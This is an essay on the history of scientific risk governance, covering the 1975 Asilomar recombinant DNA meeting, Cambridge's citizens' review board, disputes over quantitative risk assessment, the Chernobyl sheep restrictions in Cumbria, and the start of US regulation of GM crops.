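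Anderson was disputing what Abbott calls jurisdiction. The feared accident was an epidemic, but most of the people judging it were experts on genes. His own expertise gave him reason to be less alarmed, because he and another British scientist had evidence that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass its new DNA to other bacteria in the gut. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, wanted more caution than his colleagues did. His working group on animal viruses proposed to continue under existing precautions for moderately risky work, and Lewis alone wrote a minority report asking it to wait for safer carriers of the DNA. A day later, an amended report came closer to his view.

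The experts also had interests of their own. Stanley Cohen of Stanford worked on plasmids, small rings of DNA that can move between bacteria. In 1974 he learned that Berg's planning committee included no plasmid specialists. He feared that the pause would single out his field and threatened to write his own letter. Berg then asked him to sign the committee's letter. Fredrickson describes similar suspicions at Asilomar, where specialists in each field worried that outsiders would impose restrictions on it.

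Later evidence mostly favored Anderson. Scientists who met in 1977 concluded that the conversion of K-12 into an epidemic germ was not a serious hazard. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that by 1995 researchers had carried out millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. This doesn't show that the caution was foolish in 1975, when the only way to get the evidence was to do the experiments in question. Anderson himself voted for the final statement, because he hadn't had time to consider everything and couldn't be completely negative.

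### The lawyers' evening

On Wednesday night, Alexander Capron, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the scientists that their highly technical sessions looked like "counter-phobic behavior", and that the public and the government would insist on a say. Dworkin, another lawyer, then explained that they could be liable if their work injured someone. He mentioned in passing that the secretary of labor might have final authority over their experiments, since laboratories are workplaces. According to Fredrickson, this prospect kept coming up for the rest of the evening, and the scientists resolved to close ranks. Dworkin was astonished that such elementary law frightened them so much.

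Avoiding outside control had been one of the organizers' aims from early on. *Asilomar déjà vu?* (Stevens and Newman, 2025) quotes a 1974 talk in which David Baltimore, one of the organizers, described the coming meeting as a way of "avoiding governmental responses". Dworkin told the scientists to err on the side of regulating themselves too much if they wanted to keep others out. The threat that others would take over the decision therefore probably made the rules stricter. It may also have helped keep the agenda narrow, because scientists who wanted to keep control of the decision had strong reason to finish on time with an answer about containment.

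The organizers wrote a statement overnight and handed it out at 8:30 on Thursday morning, and the meeting had to end at noon. Participants called out amendments faster than anyone could write them down. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, complained that the organizers were forcing the statement through, and Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. When Berg called for the final vote, only about four people voted against it. Under the statement, most research could resume, with physical barriers and weakened microbes to match the estimated risk of each experiment, but researchers would put off the most dangerous experiments.

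The meeting had no legal power, which Dworkin considered its basic failing. But the next day NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met for the first time and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories, so an invited group of scientists had in effect written federal policy.

### Weapons, human genes and patents

Of the three large subjects missing from the discussion at Asilomar, one, biological weapons, was itself a matter of safety. In May 1975 Baltimore (1975) wrote to the head of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that the new technique inherently had the potential to create such weapons. He explained that the meeting had not discussed this because the organizers were more concerned about the possible effects of current research on public health. He asked whether the treaty banning biological weapons covered the technique. The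 Soviet Union had signed that treaty but had recently begun a huge secret weapons program, and Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. An open discussion with them present would probably have achieved little. The organizers' frame was still narrower than safety in general, since it covered accidents and left out deliberate misuse.

The meeting also did not cover the alteration of human genes. The historian Charles Weiner, whom Stevens and Newman quote, said the organizers excluded ethical issues, including human genetic intervention, and focused on the safety of the tools, "on the means, not the ends".

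Commercial use was much closer. According to Cobb, Berg was horrified to learn, a few weeks before the meeting, that Stanford and the University of California had secretly sought a patent on a key technique, Cohen and Boyer's method of splicing genes. Both men were at Asilomar. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out, the scientists' effort to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich. That seems right. People setting the rules for a technique would normally be expected to disclose that their employers hope to own it. The agenda therefore seems to have protected the meeting's credibility as well as saving time.

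Dworkin noticed a still more basic omission, which was that nobody at Asilomar raised the possibility of not doing the research at all.

### A city writes its own rules

Harvard wanted a laboratory for recombinant DNA work at the P3 level, the second strictest of four levels of physical containment, with controlled entry and air pressure that keeps microbes from drifting out. The university began quietly, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the dispute's effects on Boston's biotechnology industry. In February 1976 Harvard placed a short notice in the classified pages of a Cambridge newspaper about plans to "renovate" space for work on cells, tumors, viruses and plasmids. The notice did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came to the public meeting. But several Harvard biologists objected to the laboratory, and in June a Boston weekly ran a cover story called "Biohazards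 at Harvard".

Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a parking lot, called a public hearing for June 23, 1976, the day NIH released its guidelines for the research. High school students opened the hearing by singing "This Land Is Your Land", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. After a second hearing in July, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month pause on P3 and P4 experiments and agreed to set up a review board. The hearings may have been less open than they looked. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the lists of speakers on both sides.

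In the letter that established the board (City of Cambridge, 1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained why he had rejected two other designs. If the panel included supporters and opponents, they would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. A panel of scientists would have preconceived views, since the issue had arisen from a dispute among scientists. Residents also worried about letting people with an interest in the experiments control them. He therefore chose citizens, including a former mayor who ran a business, a structural engineer, a nurse and social worker, and a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board. One member was a physician certified in infectious diseases, so the board had some of the expertise that Anderson had found lacking in the panel at Asilomar.

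Sullivan made an unusual choice of members but gave them a conventional task, which was to consider whether P3 research might have "any adverse effect on public health within the City". The board could examine containment, monitoring and plans for fires and other accidents. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard biologist who took part in the debate, remembered one group who thought that moving genes between species violated God's law. To address the board's question, they would have had to talk about safety measures such as air filters instead, much like the dairy farmer at a reactor hearing.

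The board heard about 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, deliberated for another 25 hours, and decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. As Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually*, the biologists George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board. Meselson's one reservation was that the board wanted P3 laboratories to use only bacteria so weakened that they would rarely survive outside. He thought these precautions were strong enough for P4 experiments.

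The council voted 9 to 0 on February 7, 1977, to turn most of the board's advice into law. City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) covered every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever paid for it. Laboratories had to write a safety manual, train their workers, test their engineered microbes for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to find out whether any were living in the workers' guts. Each institution's safety committee had to include technicians and at least one outside community representative, and a new city committee would oversee them all. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Vellucci, who had proposed banning the research completely, voted for the ordinance only after his proposal failed, and then filed an affidavit to record that he still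 opposed it.

Cambridge has had a very good reputation. *A Controversy On Tape*, a study of how people remember the controversy, found that Asilomar is associated with self-regulation and strategic secrecy, and Cambridge with public participation. Laypeople did take over the decision in Cambridge, and technicians gained a voice in the safety of their own workplace, which they had not had at Asilomar. But the agenda hardly changed. Nobody asked the board whether the city wanted to become a center of genetic engineering or who would profit if it did. The geneticist George Church, then a young researcher at Harvard, later complained that the Cambridge debate had also ignored deliberate misuse.

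The Cambridge citizens' board may have reached almost the same answer as the experts because the experts had judged well, or because it considered the same question and much of the same evidence. The case doesn't show which mattered more. Together, the expert meeting and the citizens' board do show that changing a panel's members isn't enough to change its agenda. The safety frame is one explanation, but there are others. The ordinance amended the city code's chapter on health and housing, and public health was probably the most secure legal basis for regulating a university's laboratories. Many residents were also afraid of disease and may have wanted the board to deal with that first.

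Unlike California in the nuclear case, Cambridge was free to set a stricter safety standard than the federal one. Berg's fellow organizer Maxine Singer objected that only national standards could protect the public without burdening researchers with widely varying local rules, according to the National Library of Medicine. The nuclear industry used much the same argument for pre-emption, but Congress never passed a law that took the decision on genetic engineering away from cities.

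The historian Robin Scheffler found that the local rules, once in place, helped the biotechnology industry thrive around Boston (MIT, *Beneath the biotech boom*, 2025). A company could find out what the city required before it built a laboratory. The board therefore helped to shape the local economy, although it had considered only public health.

### New members and a patent

In December 1978 the government similarly expanded the federal committee to 25 members and gave about a third of the seats to people from outside the laboratory sciences, in fields such as law, ethics and public health. The same revision relaxed many of the restrictions. Outsiders therefore gained a larger role just as the hazard the committee had been set up to control began to look small. The committee's job was still to oversee the safety of experiments, so others took up the question of who should own the results.

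That question reached the Supreme Court in 1980. Ananda Chakrabarty, who had attended Asilomar for General Electric, had altered a bacterium to break down crude oil, without using recombinant DNA. The patent office had refused to let the company patent the organism itself because it was alive. Opponents warned the Court about the dangers of genetic research and a loss of respect for life. The Court ruled 5 to 4 that an inventor could patent a living microbe he had made. Chief Justice Burger wrote that arguments about danger belonged in Congress. The judges had to decide only whether the bacterium counted as a "manufacture" or "composition of matter" under patent law.

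The safety committee had no authority over ownership, and the Court would not consider safety or the meaning of life. Both had sound reasons, but a citizen who thought these questions belonged together had nobody to take them to. Within days of the ruling, Protestant, Catholic and Jewish leaders wrote to President Carter that no public body was examining the larger moral issues. A presidential commission on medical ethics, with Capron as its executive director, took them up and reported on human genetic engineering in 1982. It could recommend further oversight but could not regulate. Stanford received its patent on gene splicing in December 1980, and licenses eventually brought in about $250 million.

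### Too early or too late

Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that the decision to leave these subjects off the agenda was "deliberate". They said there wasn't enough time at Asilomar, and that it was premature to discuss applications that were speculative and not imminent, whereas a possible danger to public health was urgent.

The participants really were short of time, since they barely agreed about containment before lunch on the last day. But the organizers had set the timetable themselves and could have held a second meeting. Their other reason is fairly convincing for human genetic engineering, because nobody in 1975 could repair a patient's genes, but it is weak for patents, since two universities were already seeking them.

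Weiner replies that the subject was hardly too new, since scientists had discussed the ethics of altering people for years before Asilomar. Berg himself had talked about the new biology over dinner in 1970 with Leon Kass, who soon afterward published a widely read article on its social consequences. Other arrangements were also possible. Fredrickson notes that after Berg's 1974 request the French government set up two committees, one for the ethical problems and another that later set safety limits. Scientists were prominent on the ethics committee as well, so this was hardly public participation, but France had at least assigned the ethical problems to a committee.

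Dworkin thought the meeting came too late. By 1975 the technique existed and scientists were excited about it, so whether to allow the research was no longer an open question. Dworkin and Berg could both be right, since in 1975 it may have been too early to know what people would do with genetic engineering and already too late to stop them from developing it.

Capron later judged the meeting more favorably than Dworkin did. In Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), an excerpt from an op-ed, he presented it as a precedent for internationally agreed limits on new science, though he added that they can be hard to achieve. The scientists probably agreed more easily because they had set the other subjects aside. That is a good argument for a narrow agenda when a group has to reach a decision, but it also makes Asilomar a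 poor model for issues that can't be narrowed. A gathering for the twenty-fifth anniversary felt less urgent because most scientists by then considered the technologies safe, according to a magazine report that Stevens and Newman quote. Disputes over patents and human genes continued.

Hurlbut (2025) objects mainly to self-regulation, arguing in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's legacy lies less in its particular rules than in the idea that scientists can win public trust by governing themselves. AI researchers went to the same conference center in 2017 to draw up principles for their own field. Hurlbut thinks this approach may secure the public's acquiescence for a while, but has ended up producing "reactive distrust". The uproar in Cambridge a year after Asilomar fits this argument. Yet the Cambridge board's agenda was about as narrow as Asilomar's, and scientists on both sides still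 praised its work. In 1976, at least, the distrust seems to have been more about who was deciding than about the questions they left out.

Human gene editing makes the narrow agenda harder to defend. *CRISPR Democracy*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology written when scientists were planning a summit on the subject, argues that the human genome belongs equally to everyone, so those who decide whether to alter it should be accountable to humanity as a whole. A committee of experts can estimate how often an edit will alter the wrong gene, but that estimate won't settle whether parents should choose their children's traits.

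### Asilomar with a wider agenda

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents came to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting. The organizers, the historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy, set out to invite a broader group than the first meeting had. About a fifth of the participants were younger researchers. The participants also included social scientists, activists for and against genetically modified crops, members of Indigenous peoples, and a ballet company. Connecticut Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) reports that one reason for the change was technical. Michael Imperiale, a biologist at the University of Michigan, said that very few people could do genetic engineering in 1975, so it made sense to put them in one room. The tools have since become cheap and widespread, and he no longer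 thinks that researchers alone should have a say.

The agenda was also wider, with five themes that included biological weapons, AI in biotechnology, and the release of engineered organisms into the environment. The 1975 meeting had largely set aside the question of release, which became a practical issue with genetically modified crops. Participants also discussed who should control biotechnology and share in its benefits. According to Cobb, who took part, younger researchers pressed these questions hardest, and some wanted community laboratories and cooperatives instead of the usual companies. Few people directly criticized the industry's pursuit of profit.

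Critics objected to familiar limits on who could attend, what could be reported and what was discussed. Stevens and Newman, writing just before the meeting, objected that organizers encouraged journalists to hold their stories until the end and that participants could declare a working discussion off the record. They also knew of at least one critic, a practicing scientist, whom the organizers had turned away. Human genetic engineering was again missing from the list of topics. Cobb confirms that it was not discussed, although a separate series of international summits had taken it up. He adds that the organizers did not choose some of the other gaps; they had proposed discussing research that makes viruses more dangerous, for example, but the discussion turned to other subjects.

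With so many subjects, the participants couldn't agree on a single position for each theme. They published 27 "entreaties", each needing support from only about 30 people. Two of them, on using biotechnology in conservation, including attempts to revive extinct animals, set out the arguments on each side. Cobb doesn't consider this a failure, because he sees the entreaties as a beginning. But the 2025 documents are requests to funding agencies, governments and other researchers, who are free to ignore them. In 1975, a federal committee adopted the scientists' rules a day after the meeting closed.

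## The dispute over risk assessment, 1982 to 2006

In the same years that the Cambridge citizens' board had to judge one kind of laboratory, American regulators had to judge thousands of chemicals, and they increasingly did so by calculating how much harm each one was likely to do. They hoped the calculations would settle arguments, but people disputed the calculations too. Scholars began to ask what the calculations left out and who should decide when experts and the public disagree.

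### Separating the estimate from the decision

By the early 1980s, federal decisions on saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde had angered industry and public-interest groups. Congress asked for a study of whether to take the scientific work away from the agencies that wrote the rules. The National Research Council published the study in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, which regulators usually call the Red Book.

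The Red Book divides a regulator's work in two. *Risk assessment* uses the available facts to estimate harm to health. *Risk management* is the choice of what to do, and here officials combine the estimate with engineering data and with social, economic and political concerns. An assessment has up to four steps. For a solvent in a city's drinking water, they would go roughly like this:

1. *Hazard identification* asks whether the solvent causes a disease, such as liver cancer, at all.
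2. *Dose-response assessment* asks how the chance of cancer rises with the amount people swallow.
3. *Exposure assessment* asks how many people drink the water and how much solvent they take in.
4. *Risk characterization* puts these together in an estimate, perhaps three extra cancers a year, with a statement of how uncertain it is.

The committee thought that risk assessment required judgment as well as science, since somebody has to choose a mathematical model to estimate the risk to people exposed to tiny doses from results in rats given huge ones. It called such choices "risk assessment policy" and wanted agencies to write them down in common guidelines. It also advised against moving assessment to a separate institute, which would respond more slowly to regulators and have no better data. Each agency was to do both assessment and risk management, while keeping them distinct in its thinking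 and documents.

Distributive questions fell under risk management. The committee recognized their importance and attributed the controversies partly to costs and benefits that "fall unequally on different groups". But its instructions did not cover broad social policy. Under the scheme, risk managers could therefore consider fairness, but only after the assessors had produced their estimate, which often added everyone's harm together.

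### Two projects with equal expected deaths

The usual way to add harms together is to calculate *expected harm*, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the size of the harm it would cause. If several accidents are possible, the analyst multiplies for each one and adds the results. Here are two imaginary projects:

| | Waste plant | Diving company |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | An explosion that would kill 200 people | Separate accidents, each killing one diver |
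| Chance per year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 for each of 100 divers |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.001 × 200 = 0.2 | 0.002 × 100 = 0.2 |
| Who might die | Tenants who live next to the plant | The divers |
| Consent | Nobody asked the tenants | The divers chose the work and can leave |
| Who benefits | Customers and shareholders elsewhere | The divers, who own the company |

Each project would kill one person every five years on average, so a regulator who looks only at expected deaths has no reason to treat them differently. Most people would see a reason to, because the tenants didn't choose the danger and the people who benefit don't share it.

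Comparing the risk to each person favors the divers. If 2,000 tenants live near the plant, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in an explosion in a given year, and each diver's risk of death is twenty times higher. An analyst could also give more weight to deaths among people who never agreed to the danger. Counting each of those deaths three times raises the plant's figure to 0.6 and leaves the divers' at 0.2, but nothing in engineering or toxicology shows that three is the right weight.

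Real statistics raise the same problem. The National Research Council's *Understanding Risk*, a 1996 report by a later committee, gives the example of American coal mining. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths per million tons fell a great deal, but deaths per thousand miners rose slightly. A government that needs a certain amount of coal could say mining had become safer, and a union leader could say it hadn't. The committee added that counting all deaths as equal is itself a judgment.

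### Winner's advice to avoid the word

In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), Winner advised environmentalists and consumer advocates to think twice before talking about "risk" at all. He called the chapter "On Not Hitting the Tar-Baby", after a folktale in which a rabbit punches a figure made of tar and gets stuck to it.

Winner starts from ordinary usage. People try to get rid of a hazard, but they sometimes take a risk, usually because they hope to gain something. If children walk to school past a deep open pit, any reasonable person will want it filled in or fenced. Once people call the pit a risk, it seems natural to ask how likely a fall is, how the danger compares with crossing the road, and whether a fence is worth the money.

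Critics who accept the word "risk" concede two points at the outset. They agree to weigh the danger against the benefits of the factory or power plant, and they agree that they share in those benefits. They also take on the burden of proof, because existing industrial practice is the standard and scientists require strong evidence before they blame it for harm. Winner's example is Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State beside an abandoned chemical dump. A geneticist reported signs of chromosome damage in residents but warned readers to be cautious because the study had no comparison group. Winner observed that the people who dumped the chemicals may not have met the standard of care expected of the study.

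Winner thought that critics who argued about risk were neglecting better arguments about justice. Given how unequally American society distributes wealth, it is no surprise that factory workers breathe worse air than executives. A critic can treat this as an injustice without first calculating the probability of lung disease.

American law gives this argument some support. In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out a stricter limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukemia, because the workplace safety agency had not first shown that the existing limit left workers at significant risk. But the burden of proof doesn't depend only on the word "risk". A company that wants to sell a new drug has to show that it is safe, even though everyone involved talks about risk. Winner's advice works only where an official has the power to act on injustice.

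Winner admitted that talk of danger could succeed where social criticism failed. Upton Sinclair, a socialist, wrote dozens of books against capitalism, and the one that changed the law was *The Jungle* (1906), which horrified readers with its account of unhealthy meatpacking plants. Winner also accepted that "risk" was the right word for early recombinant DNA research, where the uncertainty was real. He worried that people would keep using the word when they discussed deliberately altering human beings, and would approve anything that posed no substantial, measurable risk.

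### What people mean by "risky"

Psychologists found that the public and experts often judged risk by different criteria. In research that Paul Slovic summarized in 1987, several groups ranked thirty activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths. The other groups could roughly estimate annual deaths and expected few from nuclear power in an ordinary year. They ranked it high because they also considered whether people had chosen the danger, whether they could control it, how much they dreaded it, and whether it might kill many people at once.

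Slovic, who had served on the Red Book committee, concluded that there was "wisdom as well as error" in public attitudes. An accident can do enormous damage that a count of deaths would miss. Three Mile Island killed no one, but as the National Research Council noted, it ruined the company that ran the plant, raised the cost of nuclear power and increased opposition to it around the world.

The research has limits. The expert group had only fifteen members, and later experiments by Slovic and others found that people who like a technology tend to think it both useful and safe, although useful things are often dangerous. What looks like a richer idea of risk may therefore partly reflect whether people like the technology.

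In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that nobody can worry about everything, so each society picks out the dangers that help to defend its way of life and give it someone to blame. The Lele of central Africa suffered from many deadly diseases but worried mainly about lightning, infertility and bronchitis, which they connected with particular kinds of wrongdoing. Douglas and Wildavsky explained American environmentalism in a similar way, arguing that a volunteer group without a strong hierarchy can easily break up and that a frightening threat from outside helps to hold it together.

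On this account, an argument about pesticides is partly about what kind of society people want, even when everyone is talking about safety. Winner strongly disliked the book and complained that it helped social scientists feel superior to people with real grievances. The complaint is partly fair. Douglas and Wildavsky may well explain why a group worries about a river, but someone still has to test the water to find out whether the worry is justified. Their theory should also apply to people who aren't worried, and to the experts. Jasanoff (1999) made the point about experts in *The Songlines of Risk*, arguing that formal methods such as quantitative risk assessment contain cultural beliefs about what causes harm and how to deal with uncertainty.

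### Sheep, peat and caesium

Experts can also misjudge a physical danger because they know too little about the place. Brian Wynne, who had studied the Windscale inquiry, found an example in the hills above the nuclear site.

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the uplands of Britain. The government at first said there was nothing to worry about, but on June 20 it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, puts the total affected at about 9,000 farms and more than four million sheep, a fifth of the national flock.

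Three weeks seemed long enough because a lamb gets rid of half its caesium about every twelve days. The scientists assumed that the lambs would not take in much more, since caesium binds tightly to soil and stays out of the grass. That is true of the lowland clay on which researchers had tested it. But the hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays loose enough for grass roots to absorb. The lambs ate the grass, and their droppings returned the caesium to the ground. In late July the government extended the ban indefinitely.

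Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) uses interviews with Cumbrian farmers to describe what happened next. Officials advised the farmers to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass. Every hill farmer knew there was very little of it, and one said the sheep would reduce it to a desert "in days". One official hoped caesium levels would fall once the sheep were eating brought-in feed, and suggested straw, but a farmer said no sheep would look at it. Scientists also wanted to test whether bentonite, a clay mineral, would lock up the caesium, so they spread it on plots of hillside and fenced sheep inside. The farmers warned them that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition in a pen and ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the trial for that reason.

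These mistakes cost the farmers money. They could sell contaminated lambs marked with paint, but the price of marked lambs collapsed. Lowland farmers bought many of them cheaply, waited for the caesium to clear and sold them at a good profit. Some hill farmers who had followed the official advice to wait missed the deadline for compensation.

Farmers also suspected that some of the caesium came from the nearby nuclear site, which had caught fire in 1957. Scientists replied that the mixture of caesium isotopes clearly showed it came from Chernobyl. They later conceded that only about half did, and that the rest came from other sources, including the 1957 fire and weapons tests. The farmers had been suspicious largely because decades of official secrecy had made them reluctant to trust a confident denial.

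The farmers' knowledge of grazing was relevant to safety even in the narrowest sense, because the plan for keeping caesium out of food depended on where sheep would go and what they would eat. The officials ignored it anyway. Treating the question as one of safety didn't require them to, since a regulator who cares only about radiation still has a good reason to ask a shepherd. They excluded the farmers because of a belief about who counts as an expert, which is closer to what Gieryn called boundary-work.

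The evidence from Wynne's case is mixed, though it has often been used as proof that local people know better. The farmers understood sheep and pasture but had no way of knowing how caesium behaves in peat. Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had known this and had warned the government, but that physicists dominated the official advice. If so, the worst mistake came from ignoring other scientists. The interviews also took place after things had gone wrong, when the farmers had good reason to remember the experts' failures. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical review in Times Higher Education, found it hardly surprising that the local people in such studies were confused about the science and distrusted experts.

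### The case for insulated experts

Stephen Breyer, then a federal judge and soon to join the Supreme Court, thought that American regulators listened to the public too much. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), he described a toxic waste site in New Hampshire that the responsible companies had mostly cleaned up. One company went to court over the last part of the work, which would cost about $9.3 million. The site was a swamp, so no children were eating the dirt there. The remaining work would raise the number of days a year on which children could safely eat small amounts of it from 70 to 245.

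Breyer blamed a cycle in which public alarm leads Congress to write strict laws, and agencies then try to eliminate small dangers entirely while larger ones get too little attention. He proposed a small group of senior civil servants with experience in several agencies and enough protection from politics to move money to where it would save the most lives.

Cass Sunstein, a law professor, supported this approach with research on how people misjudge danger. For example, they overestimate hazards they can easily picture and may ignore how unlikely a terrible outcome is. Sunstein cited a study by Tammy Tengs and John Graham, which estimated that the country could save about 60,000 more lives a year, at no extra cost, by moving money to the most effective of 185 measures. Critics later objected that the government had never carried out most of the environmental measures in the study, and that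 much of the supposed waste was therefore imaginary.

The basic argument holds despite this objection. If one rule saves a life for $1 million and another for $100 million, choosing the second can mean that more people die, and they are victims too, although nobody can name them. A process that ignored them would be fair only to the people who took part. Sunstein also allowed officials to consider who gains and who loses, rather than follow the totals blindly. It is harder to defend the part of the proposal that gives the judgment to insulated experts.

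### Values or mistakes

Dan Kahan, another law professor, attacked that part in a long review of Sunstein's *Laws of Fear*, written with Slovic, Donald Braman and John Gastil. Kahan had already set out the argument in a blog post, *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005). The four reviewers argued that people tend to adopt beliefs about danger that fit their idea of a good society, a habit they called *cultural cognition*. Those who want strict gun laws, for instance, often care less about the number of deaths than about what guns stand for, and so do their opponents. Scientists may know more than the public about the size of a danger, but they have "no special competence to say what vision of society" the law should express.

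Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that cultural cognition is another way people make mistakes. People pick up beliefs from those around them, he argued, but a false belief about a chemical doesn't become true, or deserve to become law, just because a community shares it. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that officials who are truly committed to democracy cannot simply dismiss the public's views as errors of reasoning.

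Both sides can be right about the same person. A man who lives near an incinerator may greatly overestimate the chance of a leak and also reasonably object that the city always puts such facilities in his neighborhood. Sunstein's experts could correct the first belief, but that doesn't mean they should decide the second matter. The two are hard to separate in practice because, like the objectors at reactor hearings, he may express both as a fear of leaks.

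A later experiment gave some evidence against Sunstein's diagnosis. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016) traces the experiment back to this debate. Kahan and colleagues gave Americans a table of figures to interpret. When the figures were about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better. When the same figures were about gun control, those people divided more sharply along political lines than others did, apparently because they used their skill mainly when the obvious answer was unwelcome. Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. If the result holds, careful reasoning won't by itself remove cultural disagreement, perhaps even among insulated experts.

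Kahan also had doubts about letting the public decide. If risk laws express a vision of society, a majority can use them to impose its way of life on everyone else. Officials who talk only about costs and deaths avoid endorsing one side's way of life over the other's, and Kahan thought this dull language might prevent conflict. On this view, treating a question narrowly as one of safety protects cultural minorities by keeping cultural questions out of the decision. Kahan was "very uncertain and ambivalent" about whether that was reason enough to accept this approach.

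### Bringing the public into the analysis

The 1996 committee had already tried to avoid choosing between experts and the public. The National Research Council had asked it how to explain risk assessments more clearly to the people who used them. The committee decided that the larger problem was that many assessments addressed a question the people affected hadn't asked.

The most expensive case in the dispute over risk assessment was Yucca Mountain, the proposed burial site for nuclear waste in Nevada. The government spent billions of dollars studying the site, largely to find out whether it would leak. Many Nevadans asked why their state should take the waste when it had no nuclear power plants and had already hosted the country's nuclear tests. Others asked whether anyone needed a permanent site yet, since federal regulators thought the waste could be stored safely at the surface for decades.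 A better estimate of leakage would not have answered either question.

The committee proposed that *analysis*, the systematic methods of experts, should alternate with *deliberation*, in which officials, experts and affected people discuss what to study and what the results mean. It reasoned that governments need the consent of the people they govern, that outsiders often know things specialists don't (the Cumbrian farmers were one of its examples), and that people may be readier to accept a decision they helped to make. It also wrote that analysis could not settle some questions, such as whether a 30 percent lifetime risk of cancer for one person is better or worse than a 15 percent risk for two.

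In Chester, Pennsylvania, a poor and largely Black city with two oil refineries and a trash incinerator, the state planned to estimate only the additional danger from a new plant for treating contaminated soil. Residents said the city already had more than its share of pollution, and the regional office of the federal Environmental Protection Agency agreed to study the total danger. The new study still concerned health, but it could also show whether Chester was worse off than richer towns nearby, so the assessment now included a question about how danger was distributed.

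In a 1994 order on environmental justice, President Clinton had encouraged such studies and told agencies to consider whether their programs harmed poor and minority communities disproportionately. The order added fairness to the agenda but did not make it a secure basis for decisions, because it gave nobody a right to sue and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The committee's other examples went reasonably well. AIDS activists, who could die while waiting for a cautious regulator, helped persuade the Food and Drug Administration to speed up some drug trials. New Jersey officials who wanted to airdrop rabies vaccine for raccoons first held meetings and surveyed residents, and found broad support. The Environmental Protection Agency and the groups concerned negotiated limits on chlorine by-products in drinking water. When they found that they lacked basic data, they agreed on provisional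 limits and a plan to collect more.

These were selected cases, and the National Research Council admitted that nobody had carefully evaluated many of them or clearly defined success. It also accepted that worries about the cost were legitimate. Better evidence came in 2002, when Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford compared 239 published cases of public participation in American environmental decisions. The results were fairly encouraging, particularly where the agency was responsive and participants could discuss issues in depth. However, researchers may be more likely to write up interesting successes, and a good agreement doesn't guarantee that anyone will carry it out.

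According to Nisbet, the sheep farmers gradually came to trust scientists from a local research institute, who spoke plainly and admitted what they didn't know. In 1997 other independent experts held extended discussions with farmers and many other groups about alternatives to the restrictions, such as giving sheep clean feed or a compound that reduces caesium absorption. The restrictions stayed in place. Farmers or other groups rejected many of the alternatives, often because they would cost too much, harm the landscape or damage the natural image of hill lamb.

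The restrictions ended only after the food safety agency, under continued pressure from farmers, changed how it assessed safety. Until then it had treated any lamb above a fixed level of caesium as unsafe. In 2010 and 2011 it had experts estimate how much radiation people would actually receive from eating the meat. Even for those who ate the most, the estimate was about a fifth of the recommended annual limit. Officials discussed the findings with farmers, consulted the public, and lifted the last restrictions in June 2012, after 26 years. By then many of the farmers' children had taken up other trades, partly because the restrictions had made a precarious living harder.

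## Genetically modified crops from 1986: when only health and environmental evidence counts

The Cumbrian sheep farmers and the officials who restricted them were arguing about a danger, but many people who object to genetically modified (GM) crops would still object if they thought the crops were safe. Some don't want a few companies to own the seeds, for example, and others feel that breeders shouldn't move genes between species. Since 1986 governments have disagreed about whether officials may act on such objections. American regulators mostly can't, while Norwegian law has allowed it since 1993. The European Union gave officials some scope to do so in 2015, then removed much of it for gene-edited plants in 2026.

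### Products, not techniques

In the early 1980s companies wanted to move engineered organisms from the laboratory into fields, a step that the scientists at Asilomar had largely set aside. The Reagan administration formed a working group in 1984 to decide how to regulate these organisms. According to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), the group wanted enough regulation to protect health and the environment, but enough flexibility "to avoid impeding the growth of an infant industry".

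The group concluded that existing laws were mostly sufficient. Those laws apply to a product according to its use, so each agency took charge of the engineered versions of products it already handled. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulated food, the Environmental Protection Agency regulated pesticides, and the Department of Agriculture regulated plants that might be pests. The method used to make a product hardly mattered. The policy assumed that the technique itself posed no special risk, as the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *Guide to U.S. Regulation of Genetically Modified Food and Agricultural Biotechnology Products* explains.

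This assumption is easier to defend than it may sound. In the 1960s, American breeders used ordinary crosses to produce the Lenape potato, which made excellent chips but was later found to contain dangerous amounts of a natural toxin. A regulator who checked only engineered potatoes would have missed the toxin.

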